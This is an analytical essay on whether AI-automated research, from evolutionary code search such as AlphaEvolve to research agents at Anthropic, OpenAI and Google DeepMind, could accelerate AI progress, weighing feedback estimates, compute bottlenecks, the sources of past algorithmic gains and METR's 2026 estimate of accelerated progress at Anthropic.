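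Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms that are about 15 percent more efficient. They also assume that r is about 1, so 15 percent more research produces algorithms that are 15 percent more efficient. The feedback can therefore sustain itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

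In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points. That is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, which makes k about 0.6. A first gain of 1 percent would then grow to about 2.5 percent in total.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If engineers were really twice as productive, k would be only about 0.3. But these figures are averages over more than a year, and they expect the effect of each point to grow as models take on more of the work. Models have also improved since this calculation, so it is better evidence about the recent past than about the next few years.

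### The compute bottleneck

Automated researchers need to test their ideas, which often means training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments. Better software can increase the number of automated researchers but not the number of chips, so the researchers may have to wait for experiments to finish.

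How much this matters depends on how well research labor can replace computing power. Economists often write research output as (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is labor and K is computing power, both set to 1 at today's levels. The more negative ρ (rho) is, the less one can make up for a shortage of the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that if ρ is −0.2, even unlimited labor would speed up software progress only about 30 times. The formula with equal weights gives nearly the same limit:

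| Research labor | Output if ρ = −0.2 | Output if ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times today's | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times | 2 times |

A limit of 30 would still allow a year's progress in about 12 days, at least at first. With a limit of 2, automating research would make much less difference.

There is no fixed limit if ρ is zero, but computing power still holds back progress. Ho and Whitfill estimate that in this case computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort, so doubling labor alone raises effort by only about 26 percent. They conclude that estimates of r should be divided by three. Every central estimate in the table above then falls below 1. Forethought gives a range without a central estimate.

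Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labor can replace computing power at AI companies. Their main analysis suggests it can do so fairly easily, but according to Tadepalli, their estimates range down to no substitution at all.

Those who expect an explosion can reply that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, twice as many if training takes half as much computing power. Labor and experiments would then grow together, and there would be no reason to divide r by three. But this works only if small experiments remain useful. If each test has to use, say, a tenth of the computing power of a final training run, better software doesn't allow any more tests.

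Skilled researchers may also learn more from each experiment. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, two leading contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power. One told METR (2026) that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". But training that model takes less than two minutes on eight chips, so this is weak evidence about research on large models. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and confirm.

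AI companies can also use revenue from better models to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in a broader model of AI development, where progress can accelerate even if software feedback is too weak to cause that alone. They expect the feedback through revenue to be slower because chips and power plants take time to build.

Training data could be another bottleneck. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration but probably not stop it.

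### Where past gains came from

All these estimates depend on how fast AI algorithms have improved. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that training a language model to a given level of performance took 22,000 times less computing power in 2023 than in 2012.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the source of this gain. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much computing power each saved. Most saved less than half of it. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but using the improvements together gave only 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

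They found a likely explanation when they varied the size of the models. Before the Transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, while the smaller improvements made since 2017 saved about the same share of computing power at every size tested.

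Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these results to the much larger training runs of 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Other changes, with similar gains at every scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total, measured in doublings, and both help more at larger scales. The exact figures are uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights. Better settings for the LSTM could also have narrowed the gap. The estimates still leave a factor of about 6.5 unexplained.

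If this account is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new algorithms came from running a few old ones on more chips. The measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. If a new type of Transformer is always twice as efficient as the ordinary one, that advantage never changes, but its advantage over the LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year as training runs grow.

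This matters for r because the growth model holds hardware fixed. The table shows r for several estimates of yearly progress, if research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small scale | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
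| All stages of training, highest estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that better training data contributed more than improvements in model design since 2019. They caution that this doesn't mean the work on models was unimportant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may come from better data, but warns that changing some assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

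The past may be a poor guide to what researchers would do with fixed hardware. AI companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if the number of chips stopped growing, researchers or AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

### What evolved algorithms reveal about k

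An evolved algorithm shows the size of one gain, but k depends on the further gain it leads to. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. If k is 0.6, that saving should eventually lead to a further gain of 0.6 percent, which would be nearly impossible to separate from everything else that changes between two versions of Gemini. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a more direct test, but its base model stayed fixed, so it doesn't test the step from better algorithms to a better model.

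A long series of gains is more useful because it can show whether each gain takes more effort than the last. Automated searches record every candidate and the resources it used, so they could provide data like that from Stockfish's tests in chess. METR collected similar data on the NanoGPT speedrun, where the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026.

People needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent speed-up. This cost stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies that β in the growth model was close to zero and r would be very large. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Its figures also rest on interviews with only two contributors and on estimates from a language model of how long the other changes took.

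AI agents stopped finding improvements much sooner. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the record from March 2026. The best two were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1 percent faster. The two weakest achieved no speed-up. After about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, people would have produced more for the same money. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 percent of the best two agents' speed-up, because some changes worked only for this exact target.

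On the same problem, people got steady returns while agents got rapidly falling ones, probably because people kept trying new kinds of change and the agents mostly adjusted settings. A search may level off because it has exhausted the ideas one model can generate, even though the problem allows further improvement. A stronger model could start a new round of gains, and AI agents already held four of the contest's records by April 2026, according to an earlier METR note (2026). One stalled search is therefore weak evidence that r is below 1.

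Quick early gains are equally weak evidence that r is above 1. Searches work best on algorithms that take little compute to test, such as kernels, and the chip limits how fast a kernel can run. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to produce "growth spurts", in which k exceeds 1 for a while and then falls as the parts AI can't improve come to make up most of the remaining cost.

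## Is buying better algorithms with computing power a new route to faster AI progress?

Programmers have used machine time to get faster code since the 1950s, but one system can now work on almost any program that has an automatic test, and the system improves when its language model does. The cost of testing still limits the search, because a company can try thousands of kernels but not thousands of full-size AI models. AI companies also use agents for much of their ordinary research, which probably affects the pace of progress more than evolutionary search does. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

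### Earlier ways to buy faster code

In the 1950s, "automatic programming" meant writing in a language such as FORTRAN and letting a compiler produce the machine instructions. John Backus's team at IBM released the first FORTRAN compiler in 1957. The team worked hard to make the compiled code nearly as fast as handwritten code, because they expected programmers to reject anything slower.

In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, made a half-joking estimate of how much compiler optimization had achieved. He assumed that it made typical programs four times as fast and had taken 36 years of work. That is one doubling every 18 years, or about 4 percent a year, far slower than hardware was improving.

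Most compilers apply rules that people wrote. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described a program that instead tried every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until it found one that did the same job as a given program. It first ran each candidate on a few inputs, which quickly eliminated nearly all the wrong ones.

One of its finds calculates the sign of a number x (1, 0 or −1) in four instructions with no branches. It uses the carry, a bit the processor sets when a result doesn't fit in a register or a subtraction has to borrow. The table traces the calculation for three numbers. The answer ends up in a second register, y.

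| Instruction | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add x to itself | carry 0 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Set y to y − y − carry | y = 0, carry 0 | y = 0, carry 0 | y = −1, carry 1 |
| Set x to 0 − x − carry | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Set y to y + y + carry | y = 1 | y = 0 | y = −1 |

AlphaDev's swap move, found 36 years later, is the same kind of trick.

In the late 1990s, two widely used libraries began to tune themselves to each computer. ATLAS, from the University of Tennessee, multiplies matrices. During installation, it times many block sizes and code arrangements and keeps the fastest. FFTW, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculates Fourier transforms. On the user's machine, it times several ways of splitting a transform into pieces, such as 4 × 256 or 32 × 32 for a transform of 1,024 samples.

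FFTW also did more than adjust settings. Its developers wrote a program to generate the code for small transforms, and were surprised when it produced some new algorithms.

AlphaEvolve's best-known saving for AI, a 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time, came from choosing tile sizes for matrix multiplication. ATLAS made much the same choice in the 1990s. The main difference is that AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing tile sizes that also worked on matrix shapes it hadn't been tested on.

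### What language models add

Experts built one search space for ATLAS, which speeds up matrix multiplication, and another for FFTW, which speeds up Fourier transforms, and neither tool can do the other's job. AlphaEvolve has used the same loop for kernels, job scheduling, chip circuits and open problems in mathematics. Its users still have to supply an evaluator, but they don't have to list every possible change in advance.

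A language model can also propose changes that nobody listed in advance. In its matrix search, AlphaEvolve added random noise and a coefficient penalty. Both were known techniques, but ATLAS could have tried them only if someone had programmed them in.

The strongest argument for calling this route new is that a better language model improves the search without any other change. A faster computer lets ATLAS try its settings more quickly, but the settings stay the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test the company repeats for every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

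In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped up code by about 3 times on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was and doesn't predict savings in real training. The comparison between models is more useful. However, Anthropic doesn't report how much computing power each model used, so longer searches may explain part of the rise.

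This gives language-model-guided search a feedback loop that ATLAS lacked, in which cheaper training leads to better models and those models find further savings. Yudkowsky's self-improving compiler has a weaker loop, because running faster doesn't help a compiler find better optimizations.

### The price of one test

Old and new searches are both limited by how long it takes to test a candidate. The table shows how many candidates a search could test one after another in 30 days. The times are rough, but changing any of them by a factor of ten would not change the pattern.

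| Candidate | Time per test | Tests in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Short sorting routine | 10 microseconds | about 260 billion |
| GPU kernel | 10 seconds | about 260,000 |
| Method for training a small model | 1 hour | 720 |
| Method for training a frontier model | 3 months | none |

More machines help with the first three because a company can run many small tests at once. They help much less with the last, since a single frontier training run may already occupy a large share of the company's chips.

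Each generation of evolution must also finish before the next can build on it. AlphaEvolve made 15 rounds of changes to the program that found the 48-multiplication method. If each round required a three-month frontier training run, 15 rounds would take almost four years.

Random variation makes it even harder to test methods that need long training runs. Suppose the results of identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 percent, and a new method is truly half a percent better. For the average difference to be twice its standard error, researchers need 32 runs of each method, or 64 in total. Done one after another, these would take less than three days if each run lasted an hour, but 16 years if each lasted three months.

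Searches tend to focus on algorithms that take little computing power to test, which explains why kernels and scheduling rules figure so heavily among the successes. Gains there are also the most limited, because of Amdahl's law and the chip's top speed. The largest potential gains are from new ways of learning, which take a lot of computing power to test.

Search can still be useful when tests are expensive. The best result improves more slowly as attempts are added, so the first ten attempts are worth far more than the next ten. A company that could afford ten medium-sized training runs instead of one might gain a lot if it had ten good candidates to test. Better proposals matter most when there are few tests, and that is when a language model has the biggest advantage over random changes.

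### Small models as stand-ins

The usual way around this is to try ideas on small models, as the search for Lion did, and combine the best ones in one large training run. AlphaDev used predicted running times as a substitute for measured ones. FFTW has a similar mode that estimates which plan will be fastest instead of timing them all.

Researchers can also train models of several sizes, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a much larger model would perform.

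Such predictions can go wrong even when every small test is accurate. In the made-up example below, "error" means the part of a model's prediction error that more training could remove. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the standard method's error by 0.80 and the new method's by 0.81.

| Computing power | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.770 |
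| 100 | 0.640 | 0.623 |
| 10,000 | 0.410 | 0.409 |
| 100,000 | 0.328 | 0.331 |

The new method wins all three small tests, starting with a 5 percent lead, but loses at 100,000 times the original computing power. To predict this loss, researchers would have to distinguish 0.80 from 0.81, which is hard if results vary by about a percent from run to run.

Anthropic ran into a related problem with research by AI agents. In April 2026, it asked a group of Claude agents how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power, but the result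 didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The agents designed all the experiments, while people chose the question and the scoring rubric. This resembles an evolutionary search because the agents tested many ideas against a fixed score and shared their findings. It also has the same weakness, since the score came from small models.

### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much research their agents do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

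For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, most of that output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

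OpenAI followed this in November with a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It estimated how often agents completed delegated research tasks with no human help, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

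The kinds of task changed over this period, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed in 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model) (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

How much time a given success rate saves depends on how quickly a person can spot failures. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46 percent of the time, and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the researcher redoes every failed task, the average is 0.25 + 0.54 × 3, or about 1.9 hours, so delegating makes the researcher about 1.6 times as fast. At March's rate of 23 percent, the researcher would have been only about 1.2 times as fast. But if checking takes an hour and a half, delegating at 46 percent is slightly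 slower than doing the work by hand. The time needed to test results therefore limits agents as well as evolutionary searches, though with agents the evaluator is often a person.

Anthropic has already run into this problem. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems, and human review had become a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company now also has Claude review every proposed change.

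Google DeepMind has published less. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, said on the company's podcast in November that agents control part of its computing power and use it to plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini model. Faisal (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the company hasn't disclosed how much they control. Schock (2026) reports in *Deepmind* that Kavukcuoglu also called each generation of Gemini a handmade one-off and said recursive self-improvement was still some way off.

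Days later, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported an interview in which Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's progress. He was most likely using the term in two ways. In the second interview, it covered AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next AI systems, which is much less than a system that builds its successor alone.

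### How much of this is evolutionary search?

None of the three companies has published the share of its research that uses evolutionary search. OpenAI's September report and Anthropic's June report don't mention the method. Most of the work they describe is writing code, fixing faults, running experiments and monitoring training. An agent that finds out why a training job crashed, for example, needs to solve the problem only once and doesn't evolve a population of candidates.

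In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. AlphaEvolve would be little use here because it needs an evaluator, and nobody would write one for a fault that occurs only once.

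Google is the clearest example of a company that uses both. AlphaEvolve regularly contributes to its chip designs, while other agents run experiments for Gemini. The closest thing to evolutionary search at Anthropic and OpenAI is an agent that repeatedly edits a program to make it faster. Simple loops like this often perform as well as full evolutionary systems, so the distinction may not matter much.

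The distinction does matter for estimates of progress. AlphaEvolve's published savings are a few percent each. If AI is now making research several times faster, nearly all of that speedup must come from general agents, and the record of evolved algorithms is little help in predicting how long it can continue.

### Has AI progress sped up?

The best evidence that research by agents has sped up AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

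METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

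The central estimate is less certain than its interval makes it look. The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models reduced it to 1.4. METR had no comparison group, and performance may have improved faster on clearly defined tasks than on others. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

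*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. The report appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. These facts are a good reason to want the evidence released, but they aren't evidence that the estimate is wrong, and METR did publish the weaknesses listed above.

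### The case for rapid acceleration

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in research.

AI models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one doubling a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is three times their earlier rate. If algorithms had been contributing twice as much as computing power, the same reasoning gives a factor of 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

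Algorithmic progress depends on experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments keeps growing at its old rate, a threefold speed-up needs nine times as much labor, because the square root of 9 is 3. A twofold speed-up needs four times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra puts today's figure at perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

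If this is right, it also counts against the most severe version of the compute bottleneck. With ρ at −1 in the formula from the previous section, unlimited labor could at most double research output, and algorithmic progress at 2.5 to 3 times the old rate would exceed that limit. But if overall progress has sped up only 1.4 times, as in METR's lower result, the same arithmetic gives 1.6 to 1.8 times for algorithms, which is within the limit. So whether we can learn much about the bottleneck from this evidence depends on which of the two readings of the benchmarks we use.

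Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. METR's team saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Some forecasters had underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

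However, one year of faster progress is little data to extrapolate from. At this stage, a step up to a new, steady pace would look the same as the start of a continuing acceleration.

### The case for slower limits

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared their forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on real work. One reconstruction from benchmark scores estimated that in September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. Naam's figure for OpenAI's own research is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and the figure for Google is about 9 minutes.

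A gap that large is hard to explain away entirely, and suggests that agents are much less reliable in ordinary work than on tests. But research could still be speeding up, because an agent that fails half of its three-hour tasks can save a lot of time if people notice the failures quickly. Naam's comparison also uses little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

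The pace of progress may also depend on human judgment. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw only the work up to that point and suggested the next step, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. So a model could already help a researcher who is going wrong, but it would often have made good decisions worse.

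Researchers at OpenAI also complained about their agents' judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. If judgment is the bottleneck, better models may remove it.

Anthropic argues that progress could accelerate even if models never learn to choose good research questions, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and each researcher could direct far more of this work. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) agrees that AI is making research easier and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but argues that self-improvement won't lead to a fast takeoff.

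Hardware is a harder limit to overcome. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning experiments on them fell by 59 percent in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips were scarcer than ideas. More agents would make that queue longer unless they also chose better experiments or found ways to run each one with less chip time. Evolutionary search can reduce the chip time by finding faster kernels.
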